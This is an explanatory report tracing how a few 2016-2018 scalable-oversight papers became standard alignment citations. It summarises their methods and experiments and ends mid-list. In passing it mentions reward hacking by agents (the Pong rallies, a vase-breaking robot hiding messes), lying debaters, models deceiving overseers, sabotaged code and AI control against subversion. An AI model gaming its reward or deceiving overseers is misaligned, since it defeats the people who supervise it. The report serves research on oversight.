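# How a Few Alignment Proposals Became the Standard Citations

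## The papers that alignment research cites by default

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A large part of it deals with *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided (Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight). Authors who write about scalable oversight usually review earlier research in a page or less, and the same few references from 2016 to 2018 tend to come up. The core papers are these five:

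- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, lists practical research problems in preventing accidents with machine-learning systems. Scalable oversight is one of them.
- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, describes training an AI agent on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its behaviour. Researchers now call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.
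- *AI Safety via Debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, proposes that two AIs argue opposite sides of a question while a weaker judge picks the winner.
- *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018, introduces iterated amplification: split a hard task into easier ones, combine the answers, train a model on the result, and repeat.
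- *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*, by Jan Leike and colleagues in 2018, proposes recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next, more capable model.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) shows how these references usually appear. It proposes a way for a panel of weak AI reviewers to restrain a stronger AI agent. Its three short paragraphs on earlier work in scalable oversight name thirteen works. *Concrete Problems* comes first, as the source of the question. Debate shares half a sentence with a 2024 study of weak AI judges and with prover-verifier games, a related scheme in which one model tries to convince another that its answer is right. Two later papers on the theory of debate get half a sentence each. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling share a single sentence,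 which describes both as breaking hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise.

The other works on their list are newer. They include weak-to-strong generalization (training a strong model on a weaker model's labels and testing whether it outperforms the weaker model), Constitutional AI (replacing some human judgement with written principles) and process supervision (checking each step of a model's reasoning). The list also includes a study of how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and AI grows, and work on AI control, which looks for safeguards that still work when the model is trying to subvert them.

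*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) had reviewed much of the same work seven months earlier, though its subject is different. It studies a game in which an AI agent chooses between acting alone and asking, while a human chooses between trusting the agent and checking it. The table below compares the two reviews. Its last row is prover-estimator debate, a 2025 variant meant to deal with arguments too tangled for the judge to check.

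| Work | Overman and Bayati, 2026 | Overman and Bayati, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | Source of the question of scalable oversight | Absent |
| Human preferences | Absent | Reward modelling learns preferences from comparisons |
| Debate | Competition brings out information a weak judge might miss | Competition draws out truthful information |
| Iterated amplification | Breaks hard evaluation into simpler parts | Builds training signals by breaking up complex problems |
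| Recursive reward modelling | Same sentence as amplification | One of three references for "scalable oversight", in the introduction only |
| Constitutional AI | Principles partly replace human judgement | AI systems evaluate themselves by principles |
| Process supervision | Can beat supervision of outcomes alone | Beats supervision of outcomes |
| Prover-estimator debate | When debate stays sound despite obscure arguments | Two sentences on the problem and the remedy |

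Five of the eight works in the earlier review of scalable oversight reappear in the later one, some described in nearly the same words. The references in *The Oversight Game*, however, changed between versions. The October 2025 version cites the human preferences paper, and a later revision drops it and adds *Concrete Problems*. The main theorem is the same in both versions, so it can't have depended on either reference.

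Other groups write much the same paragraph, which is better evidence of a habit than two papers by the same two people, since those might simply share a bibliography file. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, cite every core paper except *Concrete Problems*, and they include iterated amplification and reward modelling in a one-sentence list of alternatives to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cover recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification, weak-to-strong generalization and debate in one sentence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has about a sentence each on amplification and debate. Even *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a broad paper on the failures of autonomous AI systems, has a line or two each on debate and recursive reward modelling.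 These examples are hand-picked, so they can show what the habit looks like but not how common it is.

### What a citation does

A reference can give background, supply a method, support a claim, dispute a result or credit a predecessor. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses references in most of these ways. It reports two experiments on whether people can check the answers of an AI they know is usually, but not always, right.

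Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people talking with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues, who dispute this work, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right on questions of factual knowledge if they had talked with the model for more than one turn. They suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, which would explain some of the gain without anyone having become better at oversight.

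The same authors credit the 2022 experiment's design to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. They cite a 1984 psychology study to support the claim that considering the opposite view reduces confirmation bias, and they base one of their experimental conditions on it. They cite *AI Safety via Debate* only as the source of the debate format, and neither of their experiments stages a debate.

That last use is a *background citation*: a reference that gives context, as opposed to one whose method or result the citing paper uses. A rough test is to delete the reference, along with whatever the authors took from it, and see what breaks. In the 2026 paper by Overman and Bayati, two references would bring down the whole method. One is attainable utility preservation, a technique by Alexander Turner and colleagues for keeping an agent from causing side effects. Overman and Bayati adapt its penalty:

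Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

Here qᵢ(s, a) is the score that reviewer i gives to action a in situation s, and a₀ is a cautious default action, such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ(s, a) is large when many reviewers score an action very differently from the default. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's estimate of how useful the action is and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

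The other is conformal decision theory, by Jordan Lekeufack and colleagues, which supplies the rule for adjusting λ after each step:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ is the harm the last action did, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after safe ones. In the paper's test on 300 programming tasks, with the tolerated rate set at 10%, the system accepted sabotaged code on 9.7% of them.

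The paper's definitions, proofs and experiments do not depend on debate, iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling. *Concrete Problems* is slightly harder to classify, because the paper also cites it for early work on side effects, the line of research that led to the penalty the paper adapts. That citation is closer to crediting a predecessor, but the mathematics does not need it either.

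Background citations can show a reader new to the subject how approaches differ. Overman and Bayati use theirs to contrast their method, which works on a model already in use, with approaches that change how a model is trained or have models argue with each other. But this takes only a rough idea of each proposal, and some of the rough ideas don't match. Recchia and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a sequence in which reward models help to train increasingly powerful systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes it as a hierarchy in which a higher-level model supervises each reward model. Overman and Bayati describe it as breaking problems into parts. These could be partial views of one idea, but someone who knew the proposal only from such summaries would have trouble saying what it is.

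The same work can also be background in one place and essential in another. In the sentence where Kenton and colleagues name four proposals, debate is the method they go on to train with, and the other three are context. *Concrete Problems* is cited for especially varied purposes. Kenton and colleagues cite it for reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its training signal. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cites it as one of eleven references for the single claim that the underlying problem is hard, while debate is the subject of that paper's theory. A count of citations to *Concrete Problems* or to the debate paper therefore mixes these uses together.

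### What makes a canon

A *canon* here is the set of works that a field cites by default, whether or not the citing paper uses them. It overlaps with several other lists and is easy to confuse with them.

An author can cite a proposal because readers expect to see it or because it named a problem, without holding any view on whether it works, so the default citations are not a list of the best papers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, for example, includes debate in its review, though it describes the evidence as mostly theoretical and tests at scale as limited.

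The list of default citations also differs from a list of the most used methods. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe RLHF as widely used and debate as the most widely known protocol for scalable oversight, which are different kinds of success. A list of widely used methods would keep RLHF and add newer techniques such as direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It would probably drop iterated amplification.

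The alignment canon comes from many authors deciding separately what to cite in their related-work sections, perhaps often while looking at the same sections in other papers. A teacher, by contrast, chooses and orders the readings on a textbook syllabus and can remove them.

Which papers count as canonical also depends on the body of research one starts from. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls four papers canonical, and only the 2017 paper on human preferences is also a core paper in this report. The other three date from 2021 and 2022 and are about training language models as assistants. Smart and colleagues were studying how alignment researchers think about human values, and they chose the four by their own judgement and by citation counts above 1,000 on Google Scholar. Someone who starts from scalable oversight gets the debate and amplification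 papers instead.

If most references to the core papers are background, their number is weak evidence that the proposals work. A researcher can cite a paper without testing its proposal or even rereading it. Do citations depend on experimental results at all? A background paragraph with room for a dozen references also leaves out most of what the field has tried. Newcomers read these paragraphs to learn what the field works on, so the standard citations may influence which problems they choose as well as which papers they cite.

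No published study appears to trace these citations directly, and the closest work measures other things. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is a network analysis of 6,442 conference papers that examines how separate the safety and ethics communities are. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the field by the terms that appear together in titles and abstracts. This method can show that "robust" and "control" are common words, but not why an author cites the debate paper. Conclusions about the canon therefore have to come partly from general citation data and research on citation in other fields, and some are inferences.

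## What the core papers proposed and tested

Three of the five core papers report new experiments. Only one of these reports training a system on feedback from people, using tasks that people could judge within seconds.

### Concrete problems (June 2016)

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. They wanted problems that researchers could start on with existing systems, whereas public discussion at the time focused on superintelligent machines. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

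The first two problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot that gets credit only for its main task may knock over a vase in its way, which is a *negative side effect*. If it gets credit for seeing no messes, it can disable its own vision, which is *reward hacking*. Even a designer with the right objective may find it impractical to evaluate the robot against it often, which is the problem of *scalable oversight*. The last two problems come from the learning process. *Safe exploration* means trying things out without disasters such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* means coping with conditions unlike those in training. A robot trained on a factory floor, for example, may bring harsh cleaning materials into an office.

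"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used scalable oversight in a narrower sense than the current one. (The abstract says "scalable supervision", so the name wasn't yet settled.) In the paper's example, a robot cleans an office, and the objective is how happy a user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. The user can make that judgement but can't spend hours on every training example. Training therefore relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under a rug. The term now also covers work that a person might be unable to judge even after hours of study. The 2018 papers took up that harder problem.

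For training agents when human feedback is limited, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mainly suggests semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward in only a small fraction of episodes, although its score still depends on all of them. The agent could learn to predict the missing rewards or to request the most informative ones. The paper also suggests a hierarchy in which a top-level agent assigns subtasks to the agents below it and rewards them for completing the work.

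*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes experiments for each problem but reports none. For scalable oversight, it suggests starting with a pole-balancing task in which the agent sees its reward in a random 10% of episodes, then moving to Atari games, and eventually having a person supply the rewards. Much of the rest of the paper reviews earlier research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a commonly cited taxonomy based on a survey of 170 papers, and compares three of its five problem definitions with real-world cases.

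### Learning from human preferences (June 2017)

A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, carried out something close to the last of those experiments. Their agents never saw the reward for a task and had only people's comparisons to go on. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much *predicted* reward as possible.
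2. The system picks pairs of video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks one as better, calls a tie, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that fit the person's choices so far. Its predictions go back into the first process.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted reward over each clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

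P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, then P₁ is about 0.73. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. The predictor then learns by reducing the loss

loss = −Σ (μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

where the sum runs over all the comparisons and P₂ is 1 − P₁. The weight μ₁ is 1 if the person chose clip 1 and 0 if they chose clip 2, μ₂ is the reverse, and a tie makes both one half. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and about 1.31 if they chose clip 2. The larger loss pushes the predictor harder to change its scores.

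People sometimes press the wrong button even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the probability of 0.73 to about 0.71. This assumption also keeps every probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single careless answer can't dominate the training.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback beat the standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Across the experiments, people spent between 30 minutes and five hours giving feedback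 on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The labels for an Atari game cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

The researchers also trained behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

The paper credits several earlier groups with the idea of learning rewards from comparisons. Its contribution was to reduce the human feedback required enough to make the method practical for modern deep learning. The evidence is good but thin in places. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the robotics tasks. The tasks were also easy to judge, since contractors answered most comparisons in three to five seconds. The experiments therefore address the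 problem of scarce feedback posed in 2016, but leave open what to do when a person can't tell which clip is better.

In another test that matters for the later papers, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, and the agents found gaps in the learned reward. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless identical rallies. A learned reward is as open to reward hacking as a handwritten one, and the remedy here was to keep asking people for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

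### Debate (May 2018)

A person can recognise a backflip without being able to do one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where people can't reliably judge the result either, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice. It proposes using a second AI that has a motive to point out the flaw.

Two AI debaters receive a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then names the winner, the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The debaters train by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against a copy of itself. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

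The debate proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska, and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears the full case for either place, but if both debaters choose their arguments well, the one line of argument the judge does hear should be the decisive one.

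An analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, suggests how far this could go. In the analogy, a polynomial-time algorithm stands in for the human judge, whose ability is limited. The algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

- A judge who has to find the answers unaided can solve the problems in the class P.
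- A judge who only checks an answer that someone else proposes can reach the class NP. An example is finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once: a route can be very hard to find, but it is easy to check.
- A judge who watches two perfect debaters, for a number of turns that is itself polynomial, can reach PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit is one.

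Checking a proposed answer x to a question q means determining whether ∃x H(q, x) holds, that is, whether there is an x that the judge H accepts. Adding a rebuttal y changes this to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which holds if some x survives every possible y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", and by a known theorem, polynomially many of them give exactly PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" discusses the problem of counting all the primes up to some enormous number. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count that high. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It has to divide its count between the two halves of the range, so it claims four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are two. The opponent challenges the upper half. The dishonest debater then claims one prime from 8 to 11, which is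 true, and two from 12 to 15, where the only prime is 13. After two more splits, it has to maintain that a particular number is prime, such as 15, and the judge can see that 15 is 3 × 5. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a debate about all numbers of up to 100 binary digits needs only about 100 splits.

Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, and the honest debater may have to do an impossible amount of work to find the winning reply. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later presented protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of simulation steps, even against a liar who can use exponentially many.

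The experiment was far more modest than the theory. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from only four or six random pixels of each image, using a standard collection called MNIST. Two debaters could see the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other had to lie, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. In one version, the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and in the other, the liar won if the judge made any mistake.

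| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, no commitment | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The abstract reports the first and last columns of figures, a gain of 37 points with four pixels and about 30 with six. But when the liar commits to a digit, the judge has only two digits to choose between. It has ten with random pixels and in debates without a commitment, so those debates are the closer comparison to random pixels. They show gains of 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. The commitment is still a fair part of the proposal, since debaters are supposed to state their answers first, and the honest side got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies.

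A search algorithm, rather than trained debaters, chose each pixel by trying thousands of continuations against the actual judge. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using words can lie about almost anything. So the experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage when the evidence is trustworthy, but it did not test human judges or arguments in language. The researchers also played an informal version among people, in which each side could reveal one pixel of a cat or dog photograph hidden from the judge. They found it extremely hard to lie successfully, but they published no figures.

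"AI Safety via Debate" describes several ways the method could fail. Judges might believe what they want to believe, or lose the thread of a technical debate. Training might also cycle. Once both debaters become honest, they could forget how to expose lies, and the first to start lying again would win. The conclusion describes natural-language debate as only a proposal.

### Iterated amplification (October 2018)

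Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to better understand amplification, which got its own paper five months later. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train a model on tasks for which neither a person nor a program can supply the right answers, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person can't judge the designs well at a glance, and waiting ten years to see the results is too slow.

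The person, H, therefore gets help from several copies of the current model, X. H breaks the question into subquestions, for instance about cost, usefulness and risk, gives these to the copies and combines their answers. H and the copies together are called Amplifyᴴ(X), and X learns to produce in one step the answers they reached together. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) simplifies this by defining Amp(M) as a person answering a question with access to a model M, and the training as repeatedly teaching M to imitate Amp(M).

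The 2018 version has four processes running in parallel:

1. H answers sample questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers. This saves human time.
3. H′ takes H's place and, together with X, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

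At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. X soon learns the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then handle questions that split into simple ones, X learns those answers too, and so on. For this to work, a team has to do better than a single copy of X, if only slightly. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations routinely outperform individuals, and that copies of a model have no office politics.

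They tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model receives a permutation of up to 64 items (a rule that sends each item to a place in the list) and has to say where an item ends up after k steps of applying the rule. To find the result of ten steps, the team asks where five steps lead, then where five more lead from there. The other problems were following a chain of variable assignments, finding the shortest path through a network, tracing a point to the root of its tree, and summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern.

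The model learned all five problems, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the problem, because learning how to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it. Amplification used about twice as much computing per question.

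However, a handwritten algorithm took the place of the human, H, and split problems for which the right split was already known. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments therefore do not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. They also expect realistic tasks to need far more than 24,000 examples. The result was still useful, because it was far from obvious that a model could learn from a team made up largely of its own copies without the errors taking over.

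In theory, debate and amplification are equally powerful, because PSPACE can be defined either by games with polynomially many moves or by recursion to polynomial depth. In amplification, a fresh copy of the model with no stake in the outcome answers the subquestions, while in debate, a debater defending an answer does.

### Recursive reward modelling (November 2018)

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose applying the 2017 method repeatedly. They call learning a reward from a user's feedback and training an agent on it "reward modelling". The first agent, A₁, learns from the user's unaided feedback. Each trained agent, Aₖ₋₁, then helps the user evaluate the next agent, Aₖ, during its training.

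The paper's example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To give it feedback, a person would have to read every draft in full. AI assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. These jobs are simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge whether an assistant had done them well, so the assistants can themselves be trained by reward modelling.

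The three conflicting summaries mentioned earlier each get part of this wrong. The helpers are trained agents, not reward models as Recchia and colleagues say. The parts that Overman and Bayati mention are parts of the evaluation, and the agent may do the work itself by any method. The more limited agent helps supervise the more capable one; *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reverses this hierarchy.

Leike and colleagues classify their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of the supervised learning used in the October paper. The method assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. They admit that the second assumption can fail. Checking a yes-or-no answer may be as hard as finding it, although asking for an explanation as well should help.

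Another gap is that if the assistants overlook some aspect of quality, the new agent is free to do anything with that aspect. Small errors in one round may also grow in the next. If someone could show that these errors stay within bounds, an argument like mathematical induction would establish that alignment carries over from each agent to its successor, but the paper leaves open whether they do.

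"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" contains no new experiments. Its two sets of results come from a 2018 study of Atari games by Borja Ibarz and colleagues. In one, an agent trained against a reward model that no longer received feedback, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. The other compares learned and true rewards in nine games. They agree well in some, such as Beam Rider, and badly in others, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Both sets concern ordinary reward modelling, and neither tests the recursive version. The paper includes a disclaimer near the start that its proposal is not a plan that would achieve alignment if someone carried it out. The proposal sets out the questions researchers would have to answer to find out whether reward modelling can scale.

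### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Another proposal that authors often list beside these five appeared in the same month as the 2016 paper. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. It normally assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, which rules out teaching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turn the problem into a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, θ, but only the person knows θ.

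Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. Someone acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that started with no information about θ would interpret two paperclips as a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person does better to give up 0.04 and make one of each, to signal that the preference is slight. The paper proves that acting as if alone is not always the best way to teach the robot.

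Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) also showed that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a standard but hard problem of planning under uncertainty. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation needed to solve it by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

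Leike and colleagues object that the framework only moves the difficulty. Instead of specifying the right reward, the designer has to specify how likely every possible reward is. People who knew their own θ could tell the robot, but real users can't state all their preferences. This is a strong objection to the game as a practical method, but a weaker one to the game as a definition of the problem. Christiano and colleagues use the game as a definition when they describe their 2017 method as a special case in which the person can only state preferences.

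### Authors and mutual citations

The table lists the authors' employers as printed on the papers. The last two columns show which other core papers each paper cites and whether it cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

| Paper | Authors and employers | Core papers cited | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Amodei, Olah, Mané (Google Brain); Steinhardt (Stanford); Christiano (UC Berkeley); Schulman (OpenAI) | None, as it came first | Yes |
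| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Christiano, Amodei (OpenAI); Leike, Martic, Legg (DeepMind); Brown (none given) | Concrete problems | Yes |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Irving, Christiano, Amodei (OpenAI) | Concrete problems, human preferences, amplification | No |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | Christiano, Amodei (OpenAI); Shlegeris (at OpenAI during the work) | Concrete problems, human preferences, debate | Yes |
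| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Leike, Everitt, Martic, Maini, Legg (DeepMind); Krueger (Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as an intern at DeepMind) | All four | Yes |

Fifteen people wrote the five core papers. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote four of them, and Leike, Martic and Legg co-wrote both the fifth and the 2017 paper. Four other people, all at Berkeley, wrote the CIRL paper. Each core paper cites all the earlier ones. The debate and amplification papers cite each other because Irving, Christiano and Amodei revised the debate paper in October 2018, when the amplification paper came out.

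These papers rely on the 2017 method to different degrees. Recursive reward modelling applies it repeatedly, so the proposal would not work without it. The debate paper suggests using it to train a stand-in for the human judge, though the paper's experiment doesn't do this. The amplification paper cites the 2017 work as just one of several examples of learning from human feedback.

The references to the 2016 paper are the most surprising, given what authors now cite it for. All four later papers cite it for the danger of optimising a flawed objective. Only Leike and colleagues also cite it for scalable oversight. They describe this as training an agent with sparse human feedback, and call it a narrower version of the problem they want to solve.

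## How separate proposals came to be cited as a set

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling came out within seven months of each other in 2018. None of the three papers presents its proposal as part of a set, and they use different names for the problem. Irving and colleagues write about "aligning strong agents based on human preferences", Christiano and colleagues about tasks "beyond human scale", and Leike and colleagues about the "agent alignment problem". Writers began listing all three as answers to scalable oversight only later, but the 2018 papers helped lead to this by comparing the proposals in detail.

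### Comparisons in the 2018 papers

Irving and colleagues argue that debate and amplification are approximately equivalent. They divide amplification into three modules: an Answerer, a Questioner that splits questions into subquestions, and a Checker that combines the subanswers. In a debate, one debater does much the same job as the Answerer, and the judge does the Checker's job. The other debater differs from the Questioner because it learns by trying to win, whereas the Questioner learns to imitate the subquestions people ask. If the Questioner instead learned to expose contradictions in the Answerer's work, amplification would come close to debate. Training the debaters on statements written by people would bring debate closer to amplification.

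Debate can be shorter than amplification. In the holiday example, two statements are enough if the judge can compare any two places, because one debater names a place and the other wins by naming a better one. Amplification has to work through the whole list, and repeatedly halving a list of 1,024 places takes ten levels of subquestions. Debate loses this advantage if the Questioner trains as an opponent. Irving and colleagues conclude that there are now two proposals, that "if there are two there are likely more", and that readers should look for others.

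Leike and colleagues classed their own method as a form of amplification and reviewed six alternatives to that method: imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, myopic reinforcement learning (in which an agent maximizes only its immediate reward), imitation of expert reasoning, and debate. They discussed amplification by question-splitting under imitation of expert reasoning. Later lists keep debate and amplification and usually leave out the other four.

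Some of these omissions make sense if the problem is supervising work that people can't judge. Leike and colleagues point out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates. Myopic reinforcement learning leaves the user to work out which actions will have good long-term results.

### Hubinger's 11 proposals (May 2020)

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the three side by side in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. His abstract refers to "major contenders such as iterated amplification, AI safety via debate, and recursive reward modeling". He did not rank the 11 proposals or present them as a complete list, and he warned readers not to treat his versions as canonical.

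Most of the 11 combine a training method with a way to check the resulting model. *Transparency tools* let people inspect what a model has learned. *Relaxed adversarial training* penalises a model during training according to how likely it seems to do something catastrophic. The proposals are:

- Five versions of amplification: imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training, approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training, and two that add reinforcement learning.
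- Recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training.
- Debate with transparency tools.
- Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools, which leaves out the recursion.
- Reinforcement learning with transparency tools, in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation.
- Microscope AI, in which people study what a model has learned and use the knowledge themselves.
- STEM AI, which trains a model only on scientific and technical problems, so that it learns little about people.

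Hubinger asks four questions about each:

- *Outer alignment*: if the model really pursued its training objective, would people like the result?
- *Inner alignment*: will training produce a model that pursues this objective and not some other goal?
- *Training competitiveness*: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the method without losing that lead?
- *Performance competitiveness*: could the finished system do the work people want from advanced AI?

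In imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, a perfectly trained model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so its outer alignment depends on what those people would do. Its inner alignment depends on whether a person helped by an earlier version of the model could catch the new version deceiving them. Hubinger expects the training to be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. The finished system would fall short on hard problems if they require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

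Hubinger wrote the overview partly because most earlier work had focused on outer alignment. Seven of his 11 proposals build on the three from 2018. Later lists include those three, but without the checks he added. Authors cite the original papers for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, and rarely mention relaxed adversarial training alongside them. Microscope AI and STEM AI appear in none of the lists discussed below.

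The Hubinger proposal that joined the list, market making, isn't one of the 11 in his overview. It is a variant of debate in which a single debater tries to change the judge's belief as much as possible at each turn. Hubinger notes in a footnote that it came out after he completed the overview. Both works date from 2020, so a citation to "Hubinger, 2020" could refer to either.

### Laboratories and surveys

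Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), all but a few of them then at the AI company Anthropic, put the list under the heading of scalable oversight in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They refer to "many promising proposals for methods that could yield progress in this direction" and cite debate, market making, recursive reward modelling and amplification. They mention learning from human preferences separately, as a method already in use that the new techniques will probably build on.

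Their section on potential techniques lists plain conversation with a model, debate, market making, and a family they call "Self-Critique, Amplification and Recursive Reward Modeling". In self-critique, which William Saunders and colleagues studied in 2022, a model points out flaws in its own work to help a person evaluate it. Grouping it with the two 2018 proposals, amplification and recursive reward modelling, emphasised that all three use an assistant to raise points for the human judge to consider. It also made the differences between the two proposals harder to see.

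Bowman and colleagues also broadened the heading's meaning, defining scalable oversight as supervision that stays reliable after models reach "broadly human-level performance". They cite *Concrete Problems* for this definition, although that paper had used the term for the narrower problem of scarce human feedback. The three 2018 proposals fit the 2022 definition much better than the 2016 one.

At OpenAI, the same ideas became part of a research plan. Leike had moved there from DeepMind, and in a February 2023 talk he presented scalable oversight as the way to go beyond RLHF. As Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, put it, there had been "a bunch of ideas that have been proposed over the years", and nobody knew how well they worked. He explained where the research might lead through his own proposal, recursive reward modelling:

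1. People can evaluate level-one tasks unaided, such as checking a bug that someone has pointed out to them.
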